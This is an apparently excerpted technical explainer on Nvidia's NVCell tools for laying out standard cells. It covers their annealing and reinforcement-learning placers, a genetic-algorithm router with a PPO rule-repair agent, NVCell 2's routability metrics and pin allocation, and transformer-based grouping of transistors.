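A graph neural network turns each node into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that also reflects its neighbours. The update is

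h_i′ = Θh_i + Σ_j h_j · m(e_ij)

where h_i is the old embedding of node i and h_i′ is the new one. The sum runs over the neighbours j, and e_ij describes the edge between the two nodes. Θ and m are small networks whose values come from training. Because m depends on the edge, a neighbour connected through a gate can have a different influence from one connected through a drain.

To choose the next pair, the placer multiplies the embedding of each unplaced transistor, number by number, with the embeddings of the two transistors it placed last. Another small network converts the results into probabilities. Ren and colleagues chose multiplication because the next pair should be closely related to the last one. In the AND-OR-invert gate, once the placer has put the pair with gate C in the first column, it can place either A or B next without a break. A is better because N1 can then share the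 region marked Y with N3, and Y needs only a short wire.

The reward is the negative of the annealing cost, so a narrow placement that is easy to wire gets a higher reward than a wide one. Both placers therefore optimize the same quantity. Unlike annealing, the placer that works from left to right can't undo an early choice.

### How close it came

Ren and colleagues first trained the placer, without rewards, on placements that annealing had produced for 90% of the cells, then tested it on the other 10%. In a second test, they retrained it separately on each circuit using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method.

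| | Same width as annealing | Average increase in width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before retraining | 84% of cells | 1.3% |
| After retraining on each cell | 91% of cells | 0.6% |

Without retraining, the placer needed only seconds per cell, even on complicated ones. But this result is little evidence of what rewards can achieve, because the placer had so far learned from placements produced by annealing. The retrained results are a better test of reinforcement learning, but they require the program to learn each cell anew, and the paper does not report how long that takes.

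The average increases are small partly because they include all the cells on which the two methods tied. If the other 16% were all wider, they were about 8% wider on average, or roughly two columns in a cell of 25. After retraining, the same calculation gives about 7% for the 9% of cells that still didn't tie. The test set was small, at a tenth of the library or about 100 cells, so retraining improved the result on perhaps seven of them.

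Eight months after the preprint, Halepete (2022) gave a higher figure in a March 2022 Nvidia keynote, *Accelerating the Design of Next Generation Computing Systems with GPUs*. On one slide, Halepete describes the reinforcement learning placer as being as good as annealing on 97% of cells. Dally's DARPA slides repeat this figure. Halepete doesn't explain it either, and the same slide labels the placer "in progress".

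Nvidia also tried to patent the idea in an application from February 2022. The application, covered in Prosecution Insights' *Reinforcement driven standard cell placement*, describes combining a reinforcement learning placer with a genetic routing algorithm and a second learning model for rule violations. The US examiner rejected all the claims under review in a first, non-final decision.

### The later versions

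The reinforcement learning placer does not appear in the systems Nvidia published afterwards. In 2023, Ho and colleagues built NVCell 2 around the annealing placer and listed reinforcement learning as one direction for future research. A year later, Ho and colleagues added the neural network that groups related transistors but kept annealing for placement, giving the same reasons as Ren and colleagues had in 2020. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization*, from later in 2024, also describes the placement algorithm as based on simulated annealing.

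None of these papers explains why Nvidia left the faster placer out. One likely reason is that even a slight increase in cell width matters more than an hour of computing. Annealing is also easier to change. When Ho and colleagues added new measures of routability to the cost function, annealing could use them immediately, whereas a trained placer would probably have needed retraining. Grouping transistors then sped up the search in a different way.

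The systems published since 2021 use reinforcement learning only to repair design rule violations while wiring the cell. Dally's 2026 description fits that step but not the placement. He may have had an unpublished version in mind.

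## How does NVCell wire a cell and remove rule violations?

NVCell wires a placed cell by making many complete attempts and improving them in rounds. In each round, a genetic algorithm builds new attempts out of earlier ones, a maze router fills in the missing wires, and a reinforcement learning agent adds small pieces of metal to remove design rule violations. The process ends when an attempt has no violations or the number of rounds reaches its limit.

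Ren (2024), in *Introduction to AI for Chip Design*, a set of slides from August 2024, marks the repair agent as in production use.

### Drawing the first wires

The router works on a grid of points where the cell can have metal. It starts by breaking each connection in the netlist into pairs of terminals. In the final placement of the AND-OR-invert gate, for example, W is in two places in the PMOS row, and these form a pair. Y is in one place in each row, which gives another pair. A connection with three terminals needs at least two pairs.

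For each pair of terminals, a maze router searches outwards from one terminal. It marks the free grid points one step away, then those two steps away, and so on until it reaches the other terminal. It then follows the marks back to get a shortest path. The search always finds a path if one exists on the grid, but it treats earlier wires as obstacles. A wire that takes the direct route may completely block a later one, so the order of the connections matters a great deal. Even ten connections have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

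NVCell routes the whole cell several times, each time in a random order, and these attempts become the first generation of candidates. Some may have unconnected pairs, and many have rule violations.

The maze router can avoid most kinds of violation as it searches, by refusing paths that would cause them. The exception is the lowest wiring layer, which has the hardest rules. In the process that Ren and colleagues used, this layer was M1, and the repair agent works only there. (Ren's slides from 2024 call the layer M0, probably because newer processes have an extra layer underneath M1.)

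### Breeding better candidates

A genetic algorithm imitates breeding: it combines parts of two good solutions, makes a few random changes and keeps the best offspring. NVCell produces each new candidate as follows:

1. It picks two parents from the current generation.
2. It builds a child from wire segments of both parents (crossover) and then changes the child at random (mutation).
3. The maze router connects whatever pairs are still open, again in random order.
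4. The repair agent adds metal to the child.
5. A checker counts the violations that remain. If there are none, NVCell outputs the child and stops.

If no child is clean, NVCell keeps the best candidates from the parents and children combined. With a population of 20, each round produces 20 children, and the best 20 of the 40 candidates go on to the next round. A good parent therefore stays in the population until enough better candidates replace it. The agent's repairs appear to stay in the child, so later generations can inherit them.

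The ranking depends on two counts, the unconnected pairs and the rule violations. Nvidia's patent application on reinforcement learning for placement, in the office action that Prosecution Insights reproduces, combines them like this:

fitness = 1 / (w1 × unconnected pairs + w2 × violations)

For example, if w1 is 5 and w2 is 1, a fully connected candidate with three violations has a fitness of 1/3. It ranks above a candidate with no violations but one missing wire, which has a fitness of 1/5. Ren and colleagues note that the formula could include other measures, such as total wire length or how easy the layout is to manufacture.

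Ren and colleagues' published algorithm stops when the violation count is zero, and its stopping condition doesn't include unconnected pairs. NVCell presumably checks for those too, since a cell with a missing wire would fail LVS.

NVCell breeds the wire segments themselves. If one parent has a good solution for the left end of a flip-flop and the other has one for the right end, a child can inherit both intact. Ren and colleagues call such well-wired areas "routing islands". The US examiner cited a router for analog circuits by Liao and colleagues whose genetic version breeds the routing order instead, with a separate program drawing the wires in that order. Moving one connection forward in the order can change the path of every wire after it, including those in a part of the cell that was already fine.

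Crossover can also cut a good wire in half or join segments that don't fit, so the maze router and the repair agent work on every child before NVCell ranks it. Otherwise, the ranking would mostly measure the damage done by crossover.

### What the repair agent does

Dally's comparison with an Atari game fits the agent quite well, because the agent works from a picture, makes one move at a time and collects points. The picture shows the wires on the lowest layer, the positions of the violations, and a mask. Ren and colleagues don't define the mask in detail, but their network also applies it to its output, so it probably marks the grid points where the agent may add metal.

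In each move, the agent fills one grid point with metal. It can lengthen a wire or close a gap between two pieces of the same connection, but it can't remove a wire or shift it to another track. Many rules for the lowest layer concern the length of wires and the positions of their ends, and a little extra metal can fix violations of these rules. If a wire is on the wrong track, the genetic algorithm and the maze router have to find another route.

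The agent receives a small penalty for each move and a large reward for each reduction in violations. Ren and colleagues don't give the amounts.

A small invented example shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose there are two rules:

- A wire must cover at least three grid points.
- On neighbouring tracks, wire ends that point the same way must be at least two grid points apart.

The starting position has two wires, A and B, and dots for free points:

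```
Track 1:   .  .  A  A  .  .  .  .
Track 2:   B  B  B  B  B  B  .  .
```

Wire A is too short, which is the only violation. The obvious repair is to extend it to the right:

```
Track 1:   .  .  A  A  A  .  .  .
Track 2:   B  B  B  B  B  B  .  .
```

A is now long enough, but its right end is only one point away from B's. One violation has replaced another. Extending A to the left would have caused the same problem at the other end. The agent can solve it by extending B as well:

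```
Track 1:   .  .  A  A  A  .  .  .
Track 2:   B  B  B  B  B  B  B  .
```

It could also have continued to extend A until it passed the end of B by two points. That works too, but takes four moves instead of two. With an illustrative penalty of 0.1 per move and an illustrative reward of 1 per violation removed, the two repairs score as follows:

| Move | Extend A, then B | Reward | Extend only A | Reward |
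| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 violation left | −0.1 | 1 violation left | −0.1 |
| 2 | None left | +0.9 | 1 violation left | −0.1 |
| 3 | | | 1 violation left | −0.1 |
| 4 | | | None left | +0.9 |
| Total | | 0.8 | | 0.6 |

The penalty makes the shorter repair worth more, and that repair also leaves more of the track free. No single move in the example lowers the number of violations, so a program that only accepted immediate improvements would get stuck at the start. The agent has to learn that a move can be worthwhile because of the later moves it makes possible.

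The same thing happens in a real repair on Ren's slides. The layout starts with six violations. The agent's first addition removes none of them, and the second and third remove three each. One addition can remove several violations because one badly placed wire end can break several rules at once. The rewards are 0, 3 and 3, with no penalty for the moves, so either Nvidia had changed the scoring by 2024 or the slide simplifies it.

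### How the agent learns

The agent's neural network treats the layout as an image. Three layers of 3×3 filters turn each grid point into a list of numbers that describes the point and its surroundings. The network uses these lists to calculate the probability of filling each point. It also pools them into a single estimate, called the value, of how much reward the agent can still expect.

The network can process a cell of any width because it applies the same filters everywhere. Ren and colleagues also designed it to work with any number of connections.

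They trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. A policy is the rule that gives each possible action its probability. In PPO, the agent first plays a batch of episodes with its current policy. The training program then compares the reward that followed each action with the value the network had predicted. The difference is the action's advantage. If it is positive, the action turned out better than expected and should become more likely. The program adjusts the network to increase the average of

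min(r × advantage, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage)

where r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2.

In the example above, the better repair earns 0.8 in total. If the network predicted 0.5 at the start, the first extension of A has an advantage of 0.3, even though its immediate reward was negative. If the old policy chose that move 10% of the time, the formula rewards raising that probability to 12% but no further. The policy therefore changes in small steps, and one lucky episode can't distort it much. "Proximal" refers to keeping the new policy close to the old one.

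The agent trained only on one flip-flop, which Ren and colleagues describe in their December 2020 paper as 19 gate columns wide. Several episodes ran in parallel, and for each new one the maze router rewired the flip-flop in a different random order, so the agent practised on many faulty layouts of the same placement. The training ran on one Nvidia V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017.

### Why repair and not draw?

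Other researchers had already used reinforcement learning to draw wires, for example by having an agent choose at each step whether to extend a wire north, south, east or west. Ren and colleagues saw little point in making an agent learn this, since maze routers already do it efficiently. Repairing rule violations is also easier to learn, and should remain manageable as cells get bigger, because a violation usually depends only on the metal around it, while a long wire also depends on the layout at the other end of the cell.

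Ren (2022), in *Embracing Machine Learning in EDA* (electronic design automation, the industry's term for chip-design software), uses the router as an example of machine learning combined with a conventional algorithm. Ren contrasts this with end-to-end learning, in which a network produces the whole solution. An advantage of the combination is that the agent doesn't have to do well on every candidate, because the genetic algorithm can discard the bad ones and try others.

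### Keeping the rules outside the agent

The main argument for this design is that it doesn't need every factory rule in a particular mathematical form, such as a linear inequality, as solver-based layout programs do. A minimum wire length fits that form easily. The minimum overlap of 50 nanometres between neighbouring wires is harder to express because it applies only if the wires overlap at all, and the solver needs extra variables to represent that condition for each pair. Ren and colleagues doubt that every rule can be put into such a form efficiently, and add that engineers have to rewrite the constraints by hand for each new process or cell template.

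A separate program checks the layout after each move and reports where the violations are. NVCell's agent learns from these reports which additions help, without ever being given the rules. In a checker, the overlap rule takes only a few lines of ordinary code. *Standard cell layout generation with applied artificial intelligence* (Ren and Fojtik, 2024), a US patent granted to Nvidia in December 2024, describes the same combination of genetic algorithm, repair agent and outside checker.

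Liang, Huang and Wen, researchers at National Chiao-Tung University in Taiwan and the chip company MediaTek, describe a similar problem in *Generating Layouts of Standard Cells by Implicit Learning on Design Rules*. They argue that most earlier programs build only selected rules into the router and can't keep up as the number of rules grows.

Nvidia's checker is a Perl program called Sticks. NVCell produces only a simplified layout, in which wires are lines between points on a grid. Sticks checks this layout for violations and converts it into a full layout, with exact shapes, for Virtuoso, a widely used layout editor from Cadence.

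Sticks saves engineers from translating the rules into equations, but somebody still has to program them. The maze router also has to account for the rules for the upper layers. A new process therefore requires a new or updated checker, and the agent probably needs some retraining. That may well be less work than rewriting a solver's constraints, but Ren and colleagues don't compare the two. They also tested NVCell on only one library in each paper, so their results can't show how easily it adapts to another process. Nvidia's later use of NVCell 2 under 2nm rules is better evidence that it can be moved to another process, but it doesn't show how much work that took.

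An outside checker also has to run very often. In a hypothetical run where NVCell produces 20 candidates a round for 30 rounds and the agent adds ten pieces of metal to each, checking after every piece would mean 6,000 checks for one placement. This may be why Ren and colleagues expected a large gain in speed from rewriting both NVCell and Sticks in C++.

Another drawback is that NVCell's router may fail to find a legal wiring even when one exists, so a failure doesn't prove that the placement can't be wired. A solver that works through all the possibilities can prove that no legal wiring exists.

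### From one flip-flop to the whole library

Ren and colleagues report that the agent also worked on every other cell they tried, without further training. Their example is a special flip-flop 35 columns wide, nearly twice the width of the one used for training. The genetic algorithm's wiring has violations in several places, and the agent's additions remove them.

Their explanation is that violations are local. The rules apply only to pieces of metal within a certain distance of each other, so a violation is a small pattern of nearby wire ends, and the same patterns occur in different parts of a cell and in different cells. The filters respond to a pattern the same way wherever it is. Three layers of three-by-three filters cover a window of seven by seven points, a small part of a wide flip-flop. An agent that chooses its moves mostly from such a window has little chance to memorize the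 particular cell it trained on. Since the training wires were random, the one flip-flop probably contained most of the patterns that occur elsewhere.

This seems convincing, at least for short-range rules. Repairing violations locally has also worked on a larger scale. *EvoDRC* (2026) describes a system that cuts the layout of a whole circuit block into small areas and has a team of AI agents repair each one. The system removed 83.6% of the violations on average. NVCell's problem is different, because the system starts with blocks that a chip-design program has already wired, and a standard cell must have no violations at all.

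NVCell failed to finish nearly 8% of the library in 2021, so "worked on every cell" can't mean that every cell ended up free of violations. Presumably, either the agent reduced the violations in those cells but not to zero, or the router couldn't connect the cells in the first place. Ren and colleagues write that retraining the agent on an individual cell improves its results, but they don't say by how much.

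It is also unclear how many kinds of rule the agent had to handle. A 2025 tutorial at ASP-DAC, a design automation conference, labels NVCell's router "DP rule only". DP may stand for double patterning, in which the factory prints one layer with two masks because the wires are too close together for one. If so, the agent may have learned only one family of rules, which would make its success on unfamiliar cells less surprising.

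### The cell that nobody could wire by hand

Ren and Matthew Fojtik, a co-author of the NVCell papers, presented the router separately in January 2021. In *Standard Cell Routing with Reinforcement Learning and Genetic Algorithm*, they applied it to a number of standard cells in a process where the wires on each layer run in only one direction. The router wired one cell that was considered unroutable by hand, making it 11% smaller. Presumably the designers had settled for a wider placement after failing to wire the narrow one. Going from 18 columns to 16, for instance, would be a reduction of about that size.

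This shows that the router can beat experienced designers on a particular cell, but not how often it does so or which part of the router produced the result. A genetic algorithm that tries thousands of wirings might have found this one without the agent.

Switching the agent off and counting how many cells the rest of the router still finishes would show how much the agent contributes. Neither of Ren and colleagues' two general papers on NVCell reports such a test, although they do report what the routability network contributed to placement. In Ren's repair episode, the agent removed violations that the other steps had left, so it clearly does something useful. But a few simple hand-written repairs, such as lengthening any wire that is too short, might have removed some of the same violations.

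The router's success also depends heavily on the placement. The December 2020 and July 2021 papers describe the same routing algorithm, so much of the rise in clean cells from the first to the second probably came from choosing placements that the router could handle. Ren and colleagues say NVCell could finish more cells if the placer were allowed to make them wider, but those cells would no longer match the hand-drawn ones in area.

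## How did NVCell 2 lay out the cells that the first version could not?

NVCell 2 finished most of these cells because its placer predicts more accurately which placements the router can wire, and because the router now sets the pin positions. It kept the annealing search, the genetic algorithm and the repair agent. Ho and colleagues added two measures of routability to the placer's cost function and used an automatic search to set the weights.

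### The 94 cells

Ho and colleagues tested the changes on 94 cells that were difficult for the first version. The cells have between 14 and 114 transistors. They include 57 flip-flops, 15 latches (a simpler kind of storage cell) and 21 combinational cells, whose output depends only on their present inputs. These numbers add up to 93, so the paper's breakdown leaves out one cell. Ho and colleagues' slides label the process "tsmc5", presumably the 5nm process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

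The first version connected everything in 14 of the 94 cells, but none of its layouts was clean. In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues also report no clean layouts, but they give the number of connected cells as zero. They may have counted differently the second time.

That zero results from how Nvidia chose the cells. According to Ho and colleagues' 2024 slides, the library has 1,078 cells and the first version finished 91.2% of them, which leaves about 94. The test set is therefore probably every cell the first version could not finish.

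### Why a compact placement can be impossible to wire

Manufacturers save area by making cells shorter, and a shorter cell has fewer horizontal tracks (fewer than five, according to the 2023 slides). Each transistor terminal that needs a wire also needs a contact (a small plug up to the lowest metal layer, M0) and a piece of M0 on top of it. That piece takes up part of a track, and the design rules require a gap at each end.

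A small area fills up quickly. Suppose, as a rough example, that a cell has four tracks, and that in one stretch of the cell each track has room for two short wires end to end, which makes eight places. Each contact needs one place, and a wire that crosses the whole stretch needs two because it fills the track. Six contacts and one crossing wire just fit. A second crossing wire would raise the total to ten places, and no router could wire the cell, however long it ran. Real cells are tighter still, since a contact on the PMOS diffusion can only use the tracks above that strip.

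The simplest way to fix wiring problems is to add columns, which spreads the terminals out. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* notes that cells with these problems typically have wider layouts for this reason, and that a more compact layout can make the problems worse. But the placer is supposed to minimize width, so for a hard cell it has to find one of the few placements that are both narrow and uncrowded.

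Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, measured the effect of losing tracks by laying out the same cells with four, three and two tracks. Some cells needed extra columns. In the two-track version of a two-input AND gate, for example, one via had to move, which prevented two transistors from sharing diffusion and made the cell a column wider. Most single-row cells had no legal two-track layout. The group's solver searches all the possibilities within its rules, so a better search under the same rules would not have found one.

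### Counting contacts and crossings

The first new measure is the pin density aware (PDA) congestion metric. "Pin" here refers to the terminals of the transistors, not to the cell's outside pins. The placer slides a window along the cell and calculates for each position:

PDA = contacts needed inside the window + connections that only pass through it

Terminals that need no contact to M0 don't count. These include power and ground, and any diffusion region that two transistors share if that connection goes nowhere else. In the AND-OR-invert gate from the placement example, the internal point X needs no contact because N1 and N2 share it, but W is in two separate places and has to be wired. In this process, one contact is enough for both the PMOS and NMOS diffusion in a column if they belong to the same connection.

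Ho and colleagues work through two windows in a combinational cell with 26 transistors:

| | Needs a contact | Only passes through | PDA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Window 1 | I1, I0, I3, NET010, S0, NET035 | None | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| Window 2 | I1, I0, I3, NET010, NET017, NET015 | NET035, S0 | 6 + 2 = 8 |

Both windows need six contacts, but the second is harder to wire because NET035 and S0 also have to cross it. They have no terminal in that window, so the count leaves them out. The connections that cross the first window all have a terminal inside it and are already counted.

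The window's width depends on the process's rules for contacts and for the gaps between wire ends on M0. Engineers can also give some connections more weight. For instance, Ho and colleagues suggest a weight above 1 for I0 and I1 in the second window to penalize a split gate. This is a gate line that carries different signals in its PMOS and NMOS halves, so each half needs its own contact.

The placer can score a whole cell by the maximum over all windows, the average over all windows, or the average of the few worst, which is the option used in the slides. Most wiring failures happen near the windows with the highest counts, and a plain average could be low despite an impossible spot if the rest of the cell were easy to wire. Annealing with this score tends to even out the crowding along the cell.

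### Predicting where the wires will fail

The PDA metric is calculated for one window at a time, so it misses the trouble a connection can cause elsewhere when it has to detour around a crowded area. To account for this, Ho and colleagues trained a neural network called the lattice graph routability model. It divides the cell into columns half a gate pitch wide, which alternate between gate lines and the diffusion between them. For each column, it predicts how full the horizontal tracks will be and how likely the router is to fail there.

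The network's input is a graph with up to three kinds of node:

| Nodes | What each one records | Links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistor grid | Gate or diffusion, contacts needed, places where a contact could go, average PDA | Neighbours to the left and right, and the other transistor row |
| Pin grid on M1 (optional) | Whether a pin is there, places for a via | Neighbouring pin positions, and the transistor grid below |
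| Connections | Number of terminals to wire, width and height of the area they span | Their own terminals, and every grid point in that area |

Links between the two transistor rows also record whether both rows have the same signal at that point. The links from a connection to every grid point in its area matter most for long wires, because they give the network information about where a wire might run before the wire exists.

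Parts of the graph change as the placer moves transistors. In an example from Ho and colleagues, a connection called net32 joins two transistors. It has two terminals to wire if a diffusion break separates the transistors, and none if they share diffusion.

The training data came from placements that the router had tried to wire. For each half-column k, the network learned to predict a value that Ho and colleagues call the routability probability, although a high value means failure:

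f_k = r_k × Σ_u exp(−(k − u)² / 2σ²)

The sum runs over the half-columns u where the router left something unconnected. The exponential spreads each failure to its surroundings, and σ, which depends on the M0 rules, sets how far. The factor r_k is the number of horizontal tracks in use at k divided by the number available, so a failure counts less toward a nearby spot that has free tracks.

If the router fails at half-column 10 and σ is 2, the value there is 1 when all the tracks are in use. At half-column 12, with three of four tracks in use, it is 0.75 × 0.61, or about 0.45. At 14, with two of four in use, it is 0.07. A final step then smooths the curve. Several failures close together can push the sum above 1, so f_k is not strictly a probability.

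Training minimizes the sum of two errors. For the tracks, the error is the average squared difference between the predicted and real congestion. For the failures, the training program converts the predicted and real curves into distributions that each add up to 1, then measures how far apart they are. Adding a constant to a whole curve doesn't change its distribution, so this second error trains the network to predict which parts of a cell are worst, but not directly how bad the cell is overall.

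The placer still needs a single number for each placement, and it gets one by multiplying the predictions:

- pin access score = average of the K highest values of (pin density × failure value)
- congestion score = average of the K highest values of (track use × failure value)
- R_cell = pin access score + congestion score

The first score estimates how hard it will be to reach the transistors, and the second how hard it will be to get a wire across. Here is an invented example with five half-columns and K = 2:

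| Half-column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pin density | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Track use | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Failure value | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Pin density × failure | 0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Track use × failure | 0 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

The pin access score is (2.4 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.95, the congestion score is (0.60 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.525, and R_cell is about 2.5. Adding five empty half-columns at the far end would not change this result, although it would halve an ordinary average.

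### How well the measures predict failure

Ho and colleagues generated 2,240 placements, routed them all, and compared the outcome with what the two measures had predicted. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match:

| | Highest congestion after routing | Average congestion after routing | Extent of the failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDA metric | 0.948 | 0.954 | 0.836 |
| R_cell | 0.970 | 0.961 | 0.854 |
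| Highest congestion | | | 0.792 |
| Average congestion | | | 0.803 |

The extent of the failures is the area under the f_k curve. Both measures match this area better than the congestion the router produced does, even though they use only the placement. This fits Ren and colleagues' 2021 observation that some cells failed because the wires couldn't reach the transistors, not because the tracks were full.

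The neural network's output correlates only slightly better with the extent of the failures than the simple count does (0.854 against 0.836), and the network had the advantage of training on that kind of curve. The paper doesn't report whether the training data included any of the 2,240 placements.

According to the slides, the last column also leaves out all placements that the router completed. It measures how well the scores rank failures by severity, but the placer mainly needs to tell failures from successes. If the placements came from many different cells, part of the correlation also reflects that some cells are harder than others. Annealing has to choose between placements of the same cell, which is probably a harder test. The number of cells finished is better evidence.

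### Letting the router choose the pins

The first version's placer fixed the position of each outside pin before the router drew any wires. A pin could end up where the only route to it blocked another connection, and the router could not move the pin.

In NVCell 2 the router decides, using what Ho and colleagues call dynamic external pin allocation:

1. The program creates a virtual node for each connection that needs an outside pin. The node represents the pin but has no position in the cell.
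2. It links every point on the pin layer (M1, for example) where the pin could go to that virtual node.
3. It adds the virtual node to the list of terminals that the connection has to reach.
4. The maze router wires the cell as before.

A path can reach the virtual node only from the pin layer, so the router has to bring the wire up to that layer somewhere, and the metal there becomes the pin. The links go one way because otherwise a path could enter the virtual node from one grid point and leave it at another, and the router would treat two separate pieces of metal as connected.

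Pin positions can differ between routing attempts, and the genetic algorithm favours the attempts whose pins cause the fewest violations.

The idea is older than NVCell 2. *SP&R* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2020) used "supernodes" that cover all the candidate positions of a pin, and its co-authors included Chia-Tung Ho, the lead author of the NVCell 2 paper. Their program gives the transistors, wires and pins to a mathematical solver together, and the largest cells they report have 36 transistors. NVCell 2 uses the same technique with an ordinary maze router, which can handle much bigger cells.

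### Balancing width against wiring

With the new measures, the placer minimizes

cost = w_a × width + w_m × wire length + w_pda × P_cell + w_pred × R_cell

where P_cell is the PDA score for the whole cell. On easy cells R_cell is small, so the placer mostly minimizes width and wire length, as it did before. On hard cells the weights matter a lot. Too much weight on width still leads to narrow cells that nobody can wire, but if w_pda and w_pred are too high, the placer spreads the transistors out and the cell gets wider.

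No single setting of w_a, w_pda and w_pred suits every cell, so Ho and colleagues search for good values using multi-objective BOHB, which combines a form of Bayesian optimization with Hyperband. The Bayesian part compares the settings that have worked well so far with those that have not, and proposes new ones that resemble the good ones. Hyperband stops poor settings early and gives promising ones more computing time.

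Every trial lays out the whole cell, including placement, routing and the repair of rule violations. The program discards results with unconnected wires and compares the rest on width, rule violations and wire length. It looks for the Pareto-optimal results, meaning those that no other result beats on one measure without losing on another. If no result is best on all three measures, the program chooses by an order of priority.

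For one flip-flop in the paper, the search found a clean layout 38 columns wide, compared with 39 for the hand-drawn cell. For a latch, both layouts were 26 columns wide. The slides show a larger reduction for a flip-flop, from a baseline of 42 columns to 33. That baseline is probably also the hand-drawn width, but the slide doesn't define it.

Over the 94 cells, the search increased the number of layouts narrower than the hand-drawn ones by 18% and cut the number of wider ones by 54%. Afterwards, 21 of the clean cells were narrower, 35 were equal and 26 were wider, so about 57 layouts must have been wider before the search. The new routability terms had evidently made many cells easier to wire by making them bigger, and the search recovered part of that area.

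It didn't recover all of it. The 2024 paper gives an average width of 34.97 columns for NVCell 2 on this test set and 33.90 for the hand-drawn cells, a difference of about 3%. (The comparison may be slightly off, because NVCell 2's average can't include a cell that it failed to wire.)

### What each change contributed

Ho and colleagues added the changes one at a time and counted the results on the 94 cells:

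| | Routable | Clean | Connected but not clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First version | 14 (14.9%) | 0 (0%) | 14 |
| With the PDA metric | 50 (53.2%) | 26 (27.7%) | 24 |
| With the lattice graph model as well | 87 (92.5%) | 60 (63.8%) | 27 |
| With dynamic pin allocation as well | 93 (98.9%) | 82 (87.2%) | 11 |

"Routable" here means that the router connected everything in the cell, possibly with rule violations. The two placement measures accounted for most of the gain in routable cells, adding 36 and 37. After that, only seven cells remained unroutable, so pin allocation could add few more. It mainly reduced rule violations, raising the number of clean cells by 22. A movable pin gives the router another option when two wire ends are too close.

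The order of the rows affects how much improvement each change appears to make. Pin allocation came last, but it might have completed many of the same cells if it had come first. Improvement was easiest for the PDA metric because nearly all the cells were still unfinished when it was added. Ho and colleagues don't report a test of each change on its own.

Chance may account for a little of the gain. Annealing and routing are both random, so rerunning the first version on the cells it had failed to lay out might have finished a few of them, though it could hardly have finished 82.

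Twelve cells were still not clean. The router couldn't connect one of them, and the other 11 had remaining violations. If the rest of the library stayed clean, 1,066 of its 1,078 cells were clean, which matches the 98.9% that Nvidia reports overall.

Better placement can't solve every case, because some circuits are hard to wire as the netlist describes them, and NVCell 2 can't change the netlist. *TOPCELL* reports that NVCell 2 failed to route 2,039 of 7,918 small circuits at 2nm, or 26%. Many of the circuits were deliberate variations on the same logic function, including some that a designer would never choose, so the rate is a poor guide to real libraries. After a specially trained language model chose part of each circuit to rearrange without changing its logic, NVCell 2 could route 77.3% of the failed circuits in the test set. Models with no special training made about half of them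 routable.

The same experiment provides another test of the PDA metric, with mixed results. The trained model's circuits had both the lowest average PDA, 3.90, and the highest share of routable cells. But among the 18 untrained models, the one with the highest PDA, 4.34, also had the best success rate, 59.1%, so small differences in PDA evidently don't predict much.

### The price in computing time

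The lattice graph model takes about half a second to evaluate a placement, more than 1,000 times faster than routing it, which implies that routing takes over eight minutes. But annealing makes many changes, and NVCell 2 runs the model after each one, so placement took 4.33 times as long on average as it did without the model. If both averages describe the same runs, each change took about 0.65 seconds instead of 0.15, and an hour of annealing allowed about 5,500 changes instead of 24,000.

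The weight search multiplies this work, since each setting it tries needs at least one new placement. If it ran 50 trials for a cell, the program would place and route that cell 50 times, although it can run several trials in parallel. Ho and colleagues don't give a total running time.

A year later, its developers wrote that NVCell 2 does not scale to cells with hundreds of transistors because it runs its model repeatedly, and that it had sacrificed some width and wire length to make cells routable. Their next version kept the PDA metric and dynamic pin allocation but replaced the lattice graph model with a network that groups the transistors once, before annealing starts.

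## How do transformers and language models help with the hardest cells?

Transformers and language models help prepare a cell for the placer. In 2024 Nvidia published a transformer that sorts a cell's transistors into groups, followed by an experiment in which a language model revised the groups. A program from 2026 uses a language model to rearrange the netlist. A layout program, usually NVCell, still places and wires the cell.

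### Why groups make the search smaller

Twenty pairs of transistors can be placed in 20! orders, or about 2.4 × 10^18. If the pairs form five groups of four and each group stays together, only 5! × (4!)^5 orders remain, or about 9.6 × 10^8, which is 2.5 billion times fewer.

This only helps if the best placements are among those that remain. They often are, because a complicated cell consists of simpler circuits. A flip-flop contains inverters and latches, and transistors in the same small circuit tend to share connections, so putting them side by side reduces diffusion breaks and wire length. Cheng and colleagues tested this on a flip-flop with 24 transistors. Their program found ten groups from the netlist alone, and all ten also appeared in the best layout their solver found without being given any groups.

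The solver requires each group of transistors to form an unbroken strip of diffusion. Allowing groups of up to six transistors speeds up the search the most, but the resulting cell may be worse than necessary, or the solver may find no layout at all.

NVCell only penalizes placements that break up a group. The placer draws a box around each group and counts the transistors inside it that belong to other groups. In this invented example, the numbers show which group each transistor belongs to:

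```
PMOS row:   2  1  1  3
NMOS row:   2  2  1  3
```

The box around group 1 covers the second and third columns and contains one transistor from group 2. The box around group 2 contains one from group 1, and the third box contains none from other groups, so the total is 2. Groups 1 and 2 can't fit into three columns without overlapping like this, so a strict rule against transistors from other groups would make the cell wider. The placer instead adds the weighted total to its cost function. NVCell 2's automatic search chooses this weight along with the others.

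### How the transformer forms the groups

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. A language model takes in a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. In Ho and colleagues' 2024 method, each token represents a transistor.

First, a graph neural network turns each transistor and its connections into a list of 128 numbers. The transformer then refines the lists in three layers. In each layer, every transistor takes in information from all the others, and a score determines how much it takes from each:

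a = (h_v W_Q)(h_u W_K)ᵀ / √128 + b_distance + b_placement

Here h_v and h_u are the current lists for transistors v and u. Training sets the matrices W_Q and W_K and the two b terms. One b term depends on how many steps apart the transistors are in the netlist, and the other on whether they could share diffusion or line up vertically. A transformer can relate two distant transistors in one layer, while a graph neural network needs several because it passes information only between neighbours.

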